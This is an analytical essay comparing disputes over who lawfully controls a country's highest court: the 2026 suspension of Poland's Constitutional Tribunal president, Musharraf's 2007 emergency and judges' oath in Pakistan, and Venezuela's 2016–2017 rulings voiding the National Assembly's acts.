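On Friday 30 October 2026 the new judges entered the Tribunal's building in Warsaw, escorted by the State Protection Service. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five of them who had not taken the oath in front of Nawrocki, ordered a one-month "immediate break" in the duties of Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, and took over as acting head. She based her claim to act on seniority, which must mean seniority over her whole career as a judge, since some of her colleagues had sat on the Tribunal for years longer.

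That evening, lawyers disagreed about whether she could do this. In Rzeczpospolita's *„Prawo nie zna takiej konstrukcji”. Prawnicy o odsunięciu prezesa Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026), Jerzy Stępień, a former president of the Tribunal, said that in theory he saw grounds for the order, while the law professor Jacek Zaleśny said that the law provides for no such measure. The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski argued the next day that Święczkowski was still president and that her orders had no legal effect. The title of his article in Rzeczpospolita, *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026), raises the problem that another judge might order the same break for her.

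Tusk's defenders replied that Święczkowski had paralysed the court and that somebody had to restart it. Korwin-Piotrowska later said in a video that Święczkowski had decided no citizens' complaints in 2026 as the judge in charge of the case, and had given priority to applications from the president and the National Council of the Judiciary. If that is right, it is a serious failing and explains why people wanted him gone, but it gave nobody the power to remove him.

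### Two sets of instructions

The Tribunal's website carried the news of the suspension at about six o'clock that Friday. By 6.40 the Tribunal's account on X had posted that someone had unlawfully taken over the website, that Święczkowski was still president, and that Korwin-Piotrowska was not a judge, as Nasz Dziennik's *Przejęcie strony internetowej Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026) records. Rzeczpospolita's *Bogdan Święczkowski odsunięty od TK?* reports that the post also accused everyone taking part of the crime of a coup. Anyone who edited the website for Korwin-Piotrowska therefore risked prosecution if Święczkowski's side returned to power. The site still published her orders, and later her video. A member of the public would have found Korwin-Piotrowska in charge of the Tribunal according to its website and Święczkowski in charge according to its X account.

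Rzeczpospolita's *Wojna na zarządzenia. Korwin-Piotrowska zamyka wstęp do TK, Święczkowski daje urlopy* (2026) describes the orders that Korwin-Piotrowska and Święczkowski each gave the rest of the staff on Saturday. Korwin-Piotrowska suspended most employees' duties with pay until further notice and told them to stay away unless she called them in. She closed the filing office, so anything addressed to the Tribunal had to come by post. She also cancelled every existing authorisation to act on the employer's behalf, so only she could give instructions about work until she granted new ones. At about one o'clock Święczkowski announced his own order, in which he gave employees paid days off from 3 to 6 November and told them they need not answer summonses from unauthorised people.

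Most employees did not have to decide who was the court's president during those four days, because both claimants had told them to stay at home on pay. Perhaps neither claimant wanted to find out how many of the staff would follow. The few employees whom Korwin-Piotrowska telephoned did have to choose. If they went in, they would be helping in what Święczkowski called a coup. Staying at home meant defying Korwin-Piotrowska, who now controlled the building, five weeks after prosecutors had charged two senior colleagues for their part in Święczkowski's policy.

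Even an employee who accepted that Święczkowski was suspended might not have had to obey Korwin-Piotrowska. Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o Trybunał Konstytucyjny. Święczkowski już w kwietniu podpisał ważne upoważnienie* (2026) reports that on 2 November the Tribunal's spokeswoman pointed to a document Święczkowski had signed in April. It authorised another judge, Stanisław Piotrowicz, to direct the Tribunal's work whenever the president and his deputy were absent. Korwin-Piotrowska had cancelled Święczkowski's authorisations, but the cancellation was valid only if she was already the acting president.

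### The police at the gate

The police had less choice than the staff because their single chain of command led to the government. Officers surrounded the site on the Friday evening. PCh24.pl's *Kto kontroluje TK?* (2026) reports that protesters cut through the fence with a power tool and that Święczkowski got into the grounds, where he used a megaphone to ask the crowd behind him to stay calm and withdraw. Notes From Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) describes officers blocking his way. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal on a state visit, turned his plane round and entered the building in the early hours.

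Święczkowski demanded that the police withdraw at once and let the lawful judges return. Until 10 November, an officer could answer that he had orders and that no court had faulted them. Święczkowski and Sochański had appealed to the Supreme Court, and on 6 November one of its judges, Zbigniew Korzeniowski, held that the matter belonged to the Tribunal itself. On 10 November, other Supreme Court judges set his decision aside and then annulled the suspensions.

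Żurek dismissed the second set of rulings because two of the judges who took part, Maria Szczepaniec and Marek Dobrowolski, had joined the Supreme Court in 2018 through the reorganised Council. He cited a 2020 resolution of three Supreme Court chambers, under which a bench that includes such a judge is improperly composed. Rzeczpospolita's *Żurek kpi z decyzji SN i działań Święczkowskiego* (2026) quotes him as saying that putting any Supreme Court seal on a paper does not turn lawlessness into law.

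Gândul's *Bătălia pentru controlul Tribunalului Constituțional din Polonia continuă* confirms that the police continued to keep both men out. An officer at the gate had a ruling from the country's highest court of appeal and a conflicting order from his commander. To tell which was lawful, he would have needed to know how two judges were appointed eight years earlier. Leaving the cordon in place was the cautious course for him, but it was also what one of the two claimants needed.

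### Eight judges out of fifteen

On 3 November Korwin-Piotrowska convened the Tribunal's general assembly. Eight judges came, all elected by the current Sejm. The law requires two-thirds of the judges, which is ten for a bench of fifteen. Her supporters counted only twelve judges, which lowered the quorum to eight. They excluded Święczkowski and Sochański as suspended, and a third judge as the last holder of a seat disputed since 2015.

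All three exclusions were necessary, since with thirteen judges the quorum would have been nine. Two of them depended on an order Korwin-Piotrowska herself had issued the previous Friday. Święczkowski, in an interview quoted by RMF24's *Sędzia Korwin-Piotrowska nie odpuszcza. „TK będzie działał”. Święczkowski*, insisted that ten judges and the president, meaning himself, had to be present. He recognized only three of the eight as judges.

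The assembly met again in mid-November and lifted Święczkowski's immunity so that prosecutors could charge him, but it refused to allow his arrest. The accusations included keeping the elected judges from their work and pushing Berek, who said he was pushed while trying to enter the judges' corridor. Some of the experts interviewed for Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla prezesa i wiceprezesa TK wątpliwe* (2026) doubted the charges because they rest on a constitutional dispute. The same doubt applies to the charges against the two officials, who had far less say in the matter.

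On 26 November, four days before the one-month suspension ran out, a disciplinary panel of three Tribunal judges ruled that the suspension had been lawful. OKO.press' *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026) calls this the first ruling by a court on whether the October order was legal. That description overlooks the Supreme Court's decision of 10 November or treats it as void. The panel also suspended Święczkowski from his duties as a judge for twelve months. Federalna's *Predsjednik Ustavnog suda Poljske suspendovan na 12 mjeseci zbog spora u pravosuđu* (2026) lists his failure to follow the Strasbourg interim measure among the panel's reasons.

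Magdalena Bentkowska, who presided, had taken the oath before Nawrocki, so nobody could object to her on that ground. But she was one of the three judges who had told the press agency PAP of the takeover on 30 October, and one of those Święczkowski had tried to remove in September. Few judges on the Tribunal, if any, had no stake in the result, but some probably had a smaller stake than she did.

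Święczkowski rejected the ruling and, as Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026) reports, called the judges now running the Tribunal "robed usurpers". On 2 December Korwin-Piotrowska called another assembly for 17 December to consider a further request to lift his immunity, according to TVN24's *Anna Korwin-Piotrowska zwołała kolejne zgromadzenie sędziów TK. Chodzi o immunitet Bogdana Święczkowskiego*. She then controlled the Tribunal's building and website, while he still claimed the office.

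### Whether both governments did the same thing

Law and Justice's supporters can fairly say that Tusk's government adopted a practice it had condemned. In 2016 and again from 2024, a prime minister's office decided for itself that the Tribunal's rulings did not count as rulings because of who had sat on the bench. The Venice Commission's objection to Szydło, that only a court may declare a judgment defective, applies to Tusk as well. Law and Justice's opponents also defended a full bench of twelve in 2016, when the statute required thirteen, and an assembly of eight in 2026, when the ordinary count required ten.

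The two governments had very different reasons for their refusals, however. Szydło's government relied on a quorum rule that its own majority had enacted about ten weeks before the judgment, and the twelve judges' right to their seats was not in doubt. Tusk's government relied on faults in the judges' appointments, which its opponents had caused. The Strasbourg court had already found such a fault in 2021, and in December 2025 the EU's highest court extended the finding to the Tribunal as a whole. A tax officer who ignored a Tribunal judgment in 2016 had only the government's word that it was void, but since the EU ruling she has been able to cite a court that Poland is bound to obey.

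That difference justifies distrusting the Tribunal's rulings much more than it justifies the events of 30 October. The EU judgment concerned appointments made in 2015 and 2016. It did not deal with oaths taken in parliament or give any single judge the power to suspend a president. Ferek, who is critical of Law and Justice's record, found no legal basis for the steps of 30 October or for the assembly of 3 November. Poland is due to hold parliamentary elections in 2027, and if Law and Justice returns to government, its ministers will be in charge of the police at the gate.

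## Pakistan 2007: a court order against a new oath

On 3 November 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president and army chief, suspended the constitution and required the senior judges to swear a new oath or lose their posts. Seven Supreme Court judges ordered their colleagues not to swear it. A judge who stayed at home lost his office, whereas most of the Constitutional Tribunal's staff in Warsaw in 2026 could stay at home without choosing between its two claimed heads.

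### The election case

Musharraf, who had seized power in October 1999, tried to dismiss Chief Justice Iftikhar Muhammad Chaudhry in March 2007. Chaudhry's Court had annulled the sale of the state steel mills and kept summoning officials to produce people believed to be in secret detention. According to Human Rights Watch, lawyers protested across the country until the Supreme Court restored him in July.

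On 6 October the national and provincial legislatures elected Musharraf president again. The Court had allowed the vote but told the Election Commission to withhold formal notice of the result until the judges decided whether a serving army chief could stand. Their ruling was due by 9 November. Ministers said repeatedly that if Musharraf lost the case, the army could suspend the constitution and dismiss the judges. On Friday 2 November Aitzaz Ahsan, the president of the Supreme Court Bar Association, asked the judges to act before that happened. The Attorney General, Malik Qayyum, replied that nobody was imposing martial law, and the Court listed the application for Monday.

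### The PCO and the oath

Musharraf issued three documents on the Saturday. In the *Proclamation of Emergency* he suspended the constitution, acting as army chief because a president had no power to do so. The second document, the *Provisional Constitution Order No. 1 of 2007*, or PCO, replaced the constitution. It left parliament and the provincial assemblies sitting and required officials to keep governing "as nearly as may be" in accordance with the suspended text. Clause 3 barred courts from questioning, or allowing anyone to question, the PCO, the proclamation or the judges' oath. It also barred any "judgment, decree, writ, order or process whatsoever" against the president, the prime minister or any authority the president designated.

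Under the third document, the *Oath of Office (Judges) Order, 2007*, all judges of the Supreme Court and the high courts lost office at once unless the government offered them a new oath and they took it. The oath bound them to do their duty in accordance with the proclamation, the PCO and the law, but omitted the constitution, which Pakistani judges normally swear to defend. Judges who took the oath could not question the emergency, "notwithstanding any judgment of any court".

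Clause 3 banned questioning the PCO, but judges could have held that the ban was itself invalid, much as Poland's Tribunal refused in 2016 to apply the procedural rules it was reviewing. In a courtroom they would have heard both sides and given reasons. They might have upheld one part of the emergency and struck down another, and the dissenters would have kept their seats. The oath instead reduced the legal question to a yes or no from each judge separately, and those who said no were dismissed. If the question ever came to court, only judges who had said yes would be there to hear it.

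Other officials did not have to take an oath. The PCO kept civil servants and soldiers in their posts on the same terms, so Musharraf only needed a police inspector to come to work and follow orders as usual.

### The seven judges' order

Several judges had guessed what was coming and stayed at the Supreme Court until late afternoon, although it never sat on Saturdays. Seven of them answered Ahsan's application with a unanimous two-page order, which the newspaper Dawn reported the next day. They restrained the army chief, the corps commanders and all other civil and military officers from acting under the PCO, told judges not to take the oath, and declared that appointing a new chief justice under the PCO would be unlawful. Hibbitts (2007), in *Order against Pakistan emergency rule [Pakistan SC]*, a notice for the legal news service JURIST, described an eight-member bench, but Dawn named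 seven judges, and later judgments from both sides of the dispute also gave the number as seven.

An order like this works only if people learn of it and believe it is genuine. The government had Chaudhry escorted home, and police then surrounded his house. Someone smuggled copies of the order out to reporters. The Supreme Court later held that the registrars, who run the courts' offices, had faxed it to the senior judges that same day, and that government officials had also received it. But on Sunday, according to Dawn's *No order against PCO* (2007), a newly appointed acting registrar, Saara Saeed, announced that the Court had passed no such order. An officer in the provinces who called the Court to check would have reached her office.

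Obeying the seven judges would also have required officers to break with their own commanders. Musharraf said in his proclamation that he had reviewed the situation with the corps commanders. The commanders continued to support him, and the police detained the judges whose order they were supposed to follow.

### Who took the oath

In 2009 the Supreme Court counted the judges who had not taken the new oath. The following totals come from the figures in its ruling, which Dawn printed as *Text of Supreme Court judgment* (2009).

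| Court | Judges in office | Took the oath | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Lahore High Court | 31 | 13 | 18 |
| Sindh High Court | 28 | 4 | 24 |
| Peshawar High Court | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Balochistan High Court | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 34 | 61 |

Press reports in 2007 put the number of Supreme Court judges at either 17 or 19. The court had 17 permanent judges and, according to the 2009 count, one temporary (ad hoc) judge. Newspapers that wrote 19 may have counted a second ad hoc judge. The reports also differed on whether four or five of the judges had taken the new oath, because four took it on the Saturday night and a fifth had taken it by the end of Sunday.

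Many of the 61 judges were never invited to take the oath, because Musharraf did not want them even if they would swear. According to Dawn's *Two LHC judges refused oath* (2007), a spokesman for the Lahore High Court said that only 20 of its judges had been invited and that two of those had declined. The other 11, he said, had no right to claim that they had refused. His figures would mean that 18 Lahore judges swore, and the 2009 count of 13 matches only the number who swore on the first night. He was speaking for a court now run by judges who had taken the oath, and it suited them to make refusal look rare. But Dawn also reported from Peshawar that two judges had refused and four had not been invited, which accounts for all six in the table.

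One judge who refused, Zafar Ahmad Khan Sherwani of the Sindh High Court, said he had seen many PCOs. Dawn reports that he had told his colleagues he would not take the oath even if all of them did.

### The orders of 6 and 23 November

Musharraf had Abdul Hameed Dogar, fourth in seniority on the Supreme Court, sworn in as chief justice on Saturday night. A constitutional expert told Dawn that reversing a seven-judge order would take more than seven judges and only four were available. On Monday Qayyum announced that the government was filling the Court with judges from lower courts. He predicted that the government would then win the election case, according to JURIST's *Pakistan regime chops high court size, promotes lower court judges*. Four new judges took the oath on Tuesday 6 November, and a bench of eight sat soon afterwards.

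The government asked this bench to clarify that the seven judges had passed no order, and that if they had, it had no force. The bench granted both requests. According to Dawn's *Order against PCO reversed* (2007), it declared the order void and added that nobody should deem it to have been passed. Qayyum argued that the seven had already ceased to be judges when they made it. He was right only if the oath order was valid, a point the seven judges had decided against him. Dogar's authority to preside also depended on the oath order being valid.

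On 22 November the new Court dismissed the last challenge to Musharraf's election. The next day seven judges upheld the emergency in a case brought by Tikka Iqbal Muhammad Khan. Dogar wrote the judgment, and the other six had all joined the Court since 3 November. Earlier in the month, lawyers opposed to the emergency had told JURIST that the petition was meant to get the government's acts approved. Human Rights Watch reported that even a lawyer arguing against the emergency concluded at the hearing that the president could act in extreme circumstances.

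The judges claimed more power than the PCO allowed them. According to Business Recorder's *Supreme Court validates proclamation of emergency, PCO, follow-up actions*, they held that they could still review Musharraf's acts despite clause 3. They also held that a senior judge answers only to the Supreme Judicial Council, the body that disciplines judges. That rule should have protected their predecessors, none of whom the Council had removed, but Dogar's bench called their removals "past and closed" and refused to reopen them.

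### The charge of judicial overreach

Musharraf gave terrorism as his first reason for the emergency but devoted most of the proclamation to the judges. He accused some of them of releasing militants who went on to kill, interfering in economic policy, and humiliating officials in court until senior civil servants preferred to do nothing. He added that the judges had made the Supreme Judicial Council irrelevant and put themselves beyond discipline by restoring Chaudhry in July. Dogar's bench took up the complaint, saying that the old Court had opened thousands of cases on its own initiative and dealt with the prices of fruit and vegetables, the transfer of officials and a new town outside Murree.

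The deposed judges replied that they had only insisted on due process for everyone, including terrorism suspects. A statement on their behalf, which Human Rights Watch quotes, argued that bad government had driven people to the Supreme Court and that the judges could not turn them away.

Musharraf's complaint about the vegetable cases had some merit. People kept complaining after the emergency that Chaudhry took up too many such cases, and Courting the Law's *How the Lawyers’ Movement Reshaped the SHCBA Verdict* criticises him for opening even more of them after his return. This might have justified a constitutional amendment to narrow the Court's jurisdiction, but it did not justify dismissing 61 judges. The timing also fits the judges' explanation much better than his, since he acted within a week of the date by which the Court was due to rule on his election. The courts were also the only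 institution he purged.

### What earlier cases had taught officials

Pakistani officials in 2007 could draw on half a century of rulings about seizures of power. In *State v. Dosso*, in October 1958, the Supreme Court used Kelsen's theory to hold that a successful revolution makes its own law. President Iskander Mirza had abolished the constitution three weeks earlier, but he lost power to General Ayub Khan on the day of the ruling, so it benefited Ayub instead. An official could conclude that it was safe to obey whoever won, but that the Court would not help him predict who that would be.

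The Court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani* in 1972 and called General Yahya Khan, who had imposed martial law in 1969, a usurper. Yahya had already fallen from power. To avoid chaos, the judges excused some of his government's acts, including those needed to run the state day to day, an idea close to Lord Pearce's in the Rhodesian case. Officials now had some reason to fear serving a usurper, but only if they expected him to fall.

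General Zia-ul-Haq took power in July 1977, and within months the Court upheld his coup as a matter of necessity in *Nusrat Bhutto*. The Court used the list from *Asma Jilani*, which had excused acts already done, to permit Zia's future acts, including amendments to the constitution. In 1981, less than four years after the ruling, Zia nevertheless required the judges to take a new oath, and the chief justice who had led the Court in that case was among those who left.

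After his first coup, Musharraf reversed the sequence by demanding the oath in January 2000, before the Court had ruled. Six of its thirteen judges refused, including the chief justice, according to JURIST's *Supreme Challenge* (2007). That May, the remaining judges and their new colleagues upheld the coup in *Zafar Ali Shah*. The law report, *Syed Zafar Ali Shah versus General Pervez Musharraf* (Supreme Court of Pakistan, 2000), lists Chaudhry and Rana Bhagwandas among the judges. Both later signed the order of 3 November 2007. The judges who had refused the oath did not get their seats back. Dogar joined the Court in April 2000, after they had left, and Musharraf made Chaudhry chief justice in 2005.

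Given that record, a judge in 2007 had good reason to expect to benefit from taking the oath. Two things probably led more judges to refuse than before. This time a sitting Supreme Court had forbidden the oath before the ceremony, so refusing meant obeying a court order. Chaudhry's return in July had also shown that a dismissed judge might come back.

### The restoration and the judgment of 2009

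Musharraf gave up his army post in late November and ended the emergency on 15 December, after decreeing constitutional amendments to validate what he had done. His opponents won the election of February 2008 and he resigned that August. The new government hesitated to reinstate Chaudhry, and Dogar remained chief justice. JURIST's *Pakistan high court upholds emergency declaration, ouster of judges* (2008) reports that in July 2008 Dogar's Court published another opinion in favour of the emergency, calling it "inevitable". Chaudhry returned only in March 2009, after lawyers and opposition supporters set out to march on the capital.

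On 31 July 2009 fourteen judges led by Chaudhry declared the proclamation, the PCO and the oath order unconstitutional. They held that the office of chief justice had never fallen vacant, so Dogar had never held it lawfully. One petitioner had objected that Dogar was a judge in his own cause when he upheld the emergency. Chaudhry was now presiding over a case about his own right to the office. But in January 2014, according to Malik (2014), the Supreme Court rejected Musharraf's complaint that bias had tainted the judgment.

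To protect the public, the judges let Dogar's administrative and financial acts stand, along with rulings by judges whose appointments were void, much as the de facto officer doctrine would. They also left the 2008 election and the government formed after it untouched, relying on the same maxim Dogar's bench had used to uphold the emergency, that the people's welfare is the highest law.

They were much harder on their colleagues. Judges appointed in consultation with Dogar lost those posts immediately, although some could return to earlier ones. Existing judges who had taken the new oath in defiance of the 3 November order faced misconduct proceedings and later contempt of court proceedings. Several apologised or resigned. In its detailed reasons, which Dawn summarises, the Court called Dogar and the others usurpers who had known that the offices belonged to someone else. In 2000, Chaudhry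 and Bhagwandas had sat in seats left vacant partly by an earlier oath, and nobody punished them for it. The Court added a rule to the judges' code of conduct against supporting anyone who takes power unconstitutionally, but it applied only to future conduct.

JURIST's *Pakistan high court issues detailed judgment declaring emergency rule unlawful* (2009) quotes the judges as calling Musharraf "as much a usurper" as Yahya Khan. In both cases, judges called the ruler a usurper after he had lost power. In 2010 parliament tried to end this pattern by amending the constitution to bar courts from validating high treason, which under Article 6 includes suspending the constitution by force.

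### The treason case

In December 2013 the government of Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister Musharraf had overthrown in 1999, charged Musharraf with high treason. The charge covered only his actions in 2007, because the Supreme Court and parliament had both validated the 1999 coup. In November 2014 the special court trying him ordered the government to add three alleged accomplices, including Dogar, but higher courts reversed the order and Musharraf remained the only defendant. He left Pakistan for medical treatment in 2016 and did not return.

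The special court sentenced Musharraf to death in his absence on 17 December 2019, by two votes to one. Four weeks later the Lahore High Court held that the government had never validly set up the special court. Musharraf died in Dubai in February 2023. In January 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Lahore ruling and upheld his death sentence. The officers who had carried out the emergency were never tried with him.

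The question of judges' loyalty returned in November 2025, when parliament passed the 27th Amendment, which moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed the new court's first chief justice on the prime minister's advice. Unlike in 2007, no general had suspended the constitution, and the amendment had the required two-thirds majority, so officials did not face two rival governments. Judges who stayed on the Supreme Court did not have to swear a new oath. Two Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, still resigned, and Minallah wrote that the constitution he had sworn to defend no longer existed.

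## Venezuela 2016–2017: a court voids a legislature's acts

On 6 December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. President Nicolás Maduro's coalition won the other 55. That two-thirds majority could start the process of calling a constituent assembly and could appoint the heads of the National Electoral Council, which runs elections.

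Three of the 112 came from the southern state of Amazonas and its indigenous region. The Supreme Tribunal of Justice (Tribunal Supremo de Justicia), the country's highest court, suspended their election before the new Assembly met. Musharraf had dismissed Pakistan's judges because he feared how they would rule, but Maduro had no need to do the same. Within fifteen months, Venezuela's judges had declared everything the legislature did void and claimed its powers.

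### The Amazonas injunction

In December 2015 the outgoing Assembly, which Maduro's party controlled, hurriedly elected thirteen judges to the Tribunal. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán (2017), in *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela*, a report for the International Commission of Jurists, write that the seats were vacant because thirteen judges had retired a year early. Two of those judges later told an Assembly commission that the government's side had pressured all thirteen to leave. The outgoing majority fell short of two-thirds, but a 2004 statute let it elect judges by simple majority after repeated attempts. The report describes the Tribunal as an instrument of the executive and most of its judges as ruling-party members or former officials.

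On 29 December Nicia Maldonado, a candidate in Amazonas, asked the Tribunal's Electoral Chamber to annul the vote there. Her side relied on a recording, circulating on social media, in which an official in the state governor's office allegedly discussed paying people to vote for the opposition. The next day the judges granted an injunction suspending the election of all four deputies concerned, one of whom supported the government. They treated the recording as a "communicational fact", meaning something so widely reported that a court may accept it without proof.

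Nobody had tested whether the recording was genuine. The judges did not find that anyone had been paid, or that payments could have changed the result. The injunction may not even have ended the opposition's two-thirds majority, since its remaining 109 deputies were just over two-thirds of the 163 still seated. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights said that the supermajority was gone, but it must have been counting against all 167 seats.

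### From three deputies to the whole Assembly

The new Assembly swore in the three opposition deputies on 6 January 2016, relying on Article 187 of the constitution, which lets it judge the qualifications of its own members. On 11 January the Electoral Chamber held the three deputies and the Assembly's three leaders in contempt. It ordered the leaders to unseat the deputies, and it declared void anything the Assembly had done or would do while they sat.

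The Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2016) repeated its reasoning in a later ruling. Under Article 138 of the constitution, usurped authority is ineffective and its acts are void. It held that the three deputies had usurped their seats, so the Assembly's decisions from the moment they joined it did not legally exist. This conclusion goes much further than the premise, because a court can subtract the votes of three people who had no right to vote, and the other deputies had not usurped their seats.

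The Assembly annulled the swearing-in on 13 January. A day later the Tribunal's Constitutional Chamber accepted that the Assembly had complied, which allowed Maduro to deliver his annual report there. At that point the Assembly could still end its contempt by obeying.

Obeying the court did little to help the Assembly's legislation. According to Casal Hernández (2020), in *The Constitutional Chamber and the Erosion of Democracy in Venezuela*, the Constitutional Chamber struck down every law that the Assembly sent to Maduro for signature except one on mobile phones and the internet in prisons.

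The injunction was supposed to last only until the Electoral Chamber had tried Maldonado's complaint. By late July the chamber had not given judgment or even ruled on the objections to the injunction, which the law required it to do within eleven days. On 28 July the Assembly swore the three in again. On 1 August the Electoral Chamber found a new contempt and declared that whatever the Assembly did with the three as members was invalid. On 2 September, in a case Maduro had brought over a gold-mining law, the Constitutional Chamber held that all the Assembly's acts were void for as long as the contempt lasted.

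The September ruling made nullity depend on whether the Assembly was in contempt, which only the Tribunal could decide, rather than on whether three named people were sitting in it, which anyone could check. The Assembly unseated the three again, but the Tribunal refused to accept it. In March 2017 the Constitutional Chamber held that the Assembly had to do this at a special session, although the ruling of January 2016 had told it to use an ordinary one. The Chamber also held that the current leaders could not do it, because the Assembly had elected them in January 2017 while in contempt. That left only the leaders of 2016, whose terms had ended, so the Assembly had no way to comply.

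### Rulings 155 and 156

On 21 March 2017 the Assembly voted to ask the Organization of American States (OAS) to apply its Democratic Charter, under which member states can respond when a country's constitutional order breaks down. A pro-government deputy, Héctor Rodríguez, challenged the resolution the next day. In ruling 155, signed on 27 March, the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2017) annulled it without hearing the Assembly. The court called the deputies' conduct treason and said parliamentary immunity covered only acts within a deputy's constitutional functions. Because it also held that no deputy could perform those functions while the Assembly was in contempt, deputies could expect arrest.

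Ruling 156 followed on 29 March and concerned oil. Under Article 33 of the hydrocarbons law, the Assembly had to approve in advance any joint venture between the state and private companies. A state company, the Corporación Venezolana del Petróleo, asked the Constitutional Chamber what to do now that the Assembly could not validly approve anything. The Chamber answered, but its ruling also went far beyond the company's question.

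| Power | Who received it in March 2017 | Position after 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking any measures thought necessary to prevent upheaval, and revising statutes, including the criminal code (ruling 155) | The president | Revoked |
| Approving oil joint ventures (ruling 156) | The government, which had to inform the Constitutional Chamber | Unchanged |
| Amending Article 33 of the hydrocarbons law (ruling 156) | The president | Revoked |
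| The Assembly's powers generally (ruling 156) | The Constitutional Chamber, or a body of its choice | Revoked |

The reversal began on 31 March, when the chief prosecutor, Luisa Ortega Díaz, said publicly that the rulings had broken the constitutional order. Maduro replied that he had known nothing about ruling 156 or her statement. That night he convened the National Defence Council, an advisory body on security. The constitution gives the Assembly's president a place on it, but nobody invited him. The Council urged the Tribunal to "clarify" its decisions. The Constitutional Chamber did so on 1 April in rulings 157 and 158, which also withdrew the passage on immunity.

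The Venezuelan jurist Brewer-Carías (2017), in *La nueva farsa del juez constitucional controlado*, argued that the withdrawal was itself illegal. The code of civil procedure forbids a court to revoke its own final judgment. A court may clarify one, but only if a party asks on the day of publication or the day after, and no party had asked. Brewer-Carías is a fierce opponent of the Tribunal, but the code is explicit. He also pointed out that the finding of treason, the permission for joint ventures and the contempt doctrine all survived the withdrawal.

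### The case for the Tribunal

The Tribunal Supremo de Justicia based its argument on a real act of defiance. After a court suspended an election result, the Assembly seated the winners anyway, backed down, and then seated them again. In ruling 155, the Tribunal insisted that a public body cannot treat orders addressed to it as optional. *Argumentos sobre las sentencias del TSJ referidas a los actos inconstitucionales*, an unsigned defence of the March rulings, added that the state could not stop functioning just because the opposition had disabled its own parliament. It relied on Article 336 of the constitution, which lets the Constitutional Chamber set guidelines for correcting the legislature's failure to act.

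The thin evidence for the injunction does not answer this, because people bound by a bad injunction normally obey it and appeal. Article 187 is a better answer, but a majority that could use it to ignore election disputes could seat whomever it liked.

The Tribunal's argument for the penalty is much weaker. The Tribunal's governing statute punishes disobedience with a fine of up to 200 tax units, or 300 for a repeat offence, and Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán found no provision anywhere that voids a legislature's acts for contempt. The law faculty of the Andrés Bello Catholic University, which Brewer-Carías quotes, thought a court could at most fine the Assembly or disregard the votes of the three deputies. Subtracting three votes would rarely have changed a result. The resolution on the Democratic Charter, for example, received 90 votes, and a majority of the full house was 84.

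The claim that the state had to function is also weak because the Tribunal had itself created the gap it proposed to fill, by voiding the laws the Assembly passed. Lord Mansfield had told the jury in the Madras case that necessity requires the absence of any other remedy, and here there was an obvious one. The Electoral Chamber could have decided Maldonado's complaint and either confirmed the deputies or cleared the way for a new vote. When the jurists' report appeared in August 2017, the chamber still had not ruled, and Amazonas had gone without representation for more than a year and a half.

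On 3 April 2017 the Permanent Council of the OAS declared the Tribunal's decisions inconsistent with democratic practice and their partial revision insufficient. The Venezuelan government could object that the OAS was not neutral, since the Assembly had asked for its help and ruling 155 had accused its secretary general, Luis Almagro, of violating international law. In May 2016, however, Almagro had argued that a temporary measure exists to preserve the situation until trial, so a court cannot use one to annul acts, especially acts that nobody has yet performed. That argument does not depend on his neutrality.

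### Paying, signing and prosecuting

Under the constitution, only the Assembly can approve the national budget, but in late 2016 the Constitutional Chamber allowed Maduro to adopt it by decree, as Casal Hernández describes. On the Assembly's view, a treasury clerk had no lawful authority to make payments under that budget, including nurses' salaries. No treasury official is publicly known to have refused to pay. Lord Pearce's test from the Rhodesian case would have allowed a clerk to keep funding hospitals and refuse money for the suppression of parliament, but few payment orders identify their purpose in those terms.

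State bodies that needed the Assembly's consent for a contract could ask the Tribunal to excuse them from getting it. The central bank did this in July 2016 for a loan from the Latin American Reserve Fund. The constitution requires the Assembly's approval for contracts in the national public interest, but the Constitutional Chamber held, with almost no explanation, that the loan was not such a contract. The oil company's request in March 2017 had the same purpose. In July 2017, the Chamber relied on ruling 156 to let the government set up a joint venture without the Assembly's approval.

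A ruling from the highest court protected Venezuelan managers well as long as the government lasted. It gave less protection to a foreign oil company, which might need its contract to stay valid for decades. Article 33 still required the Assembly's approval, and a later government could argue that a venture formed without it had never legally existed. A cautious company would have wanted approval from both sides, but the Chamber had forbidden the Assembly to change the terms of a venture.

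Ortega was the most senior official to object, but at first she did nothing more. Bar associations and Venezuela's academy of political and social sciences called on her to take legal action against the judges. Her office later charged some members of the executive and their relatives. In July, the Constitutional Chamber responded by restricting prosecutors' power to bring charges. It also appointed a deputy for her, although the law let her choose her own with the Assembly's authorisation. The Tribunal began proceedings to remove her.

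The armed forces stayed with Maduro. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán report that more than 90 people died violently at demonstrations between 4 April and 20 June 2017, and they blame the state security forces and armed pro-government civilians. Military courts were trying at least 500 civilians for offences such as rebellion and treason. In ruling 155, the Constitutional Chamber had invited Maduro to revise the code of military justice because military crimes might be taking place, but it did not name any suspects. The Chamber revoked that invitation on 1 April, but the trials went ahead, so the military judges were no longer relying on ruling 155 for their authority.

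### If officials simply obey the courts

A duty to obey the highest court would have given all these officials a clear answer, the one Maduro wanted. The duty makes sense because it spares officials from taking sides in a political dispute, but it only works if the court isn't a party to that dispute. By the time of ruling 156, the Constitutional Chamber was claiming the legislature's powers for itself. But if officials may ignore any court they consider captured, they can justify what Beata Szydło's office did to Poland's Tribunal.

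A narrower rule might work better. An official could obey a court that settles a dispute between others, but refuse to act on a ruling that gives the court or its ally a power the constitution expressly assigns to someone else. Under this rule, a parliamentary clerk would have struck the three Amazonas deputies off the roll, and a treasury clerk would have questioned a budget made by decree. Both would still have been setting their own reading of the constitution against that of the court with the final say on its meaning, and almost no other officials would have been doing the same.

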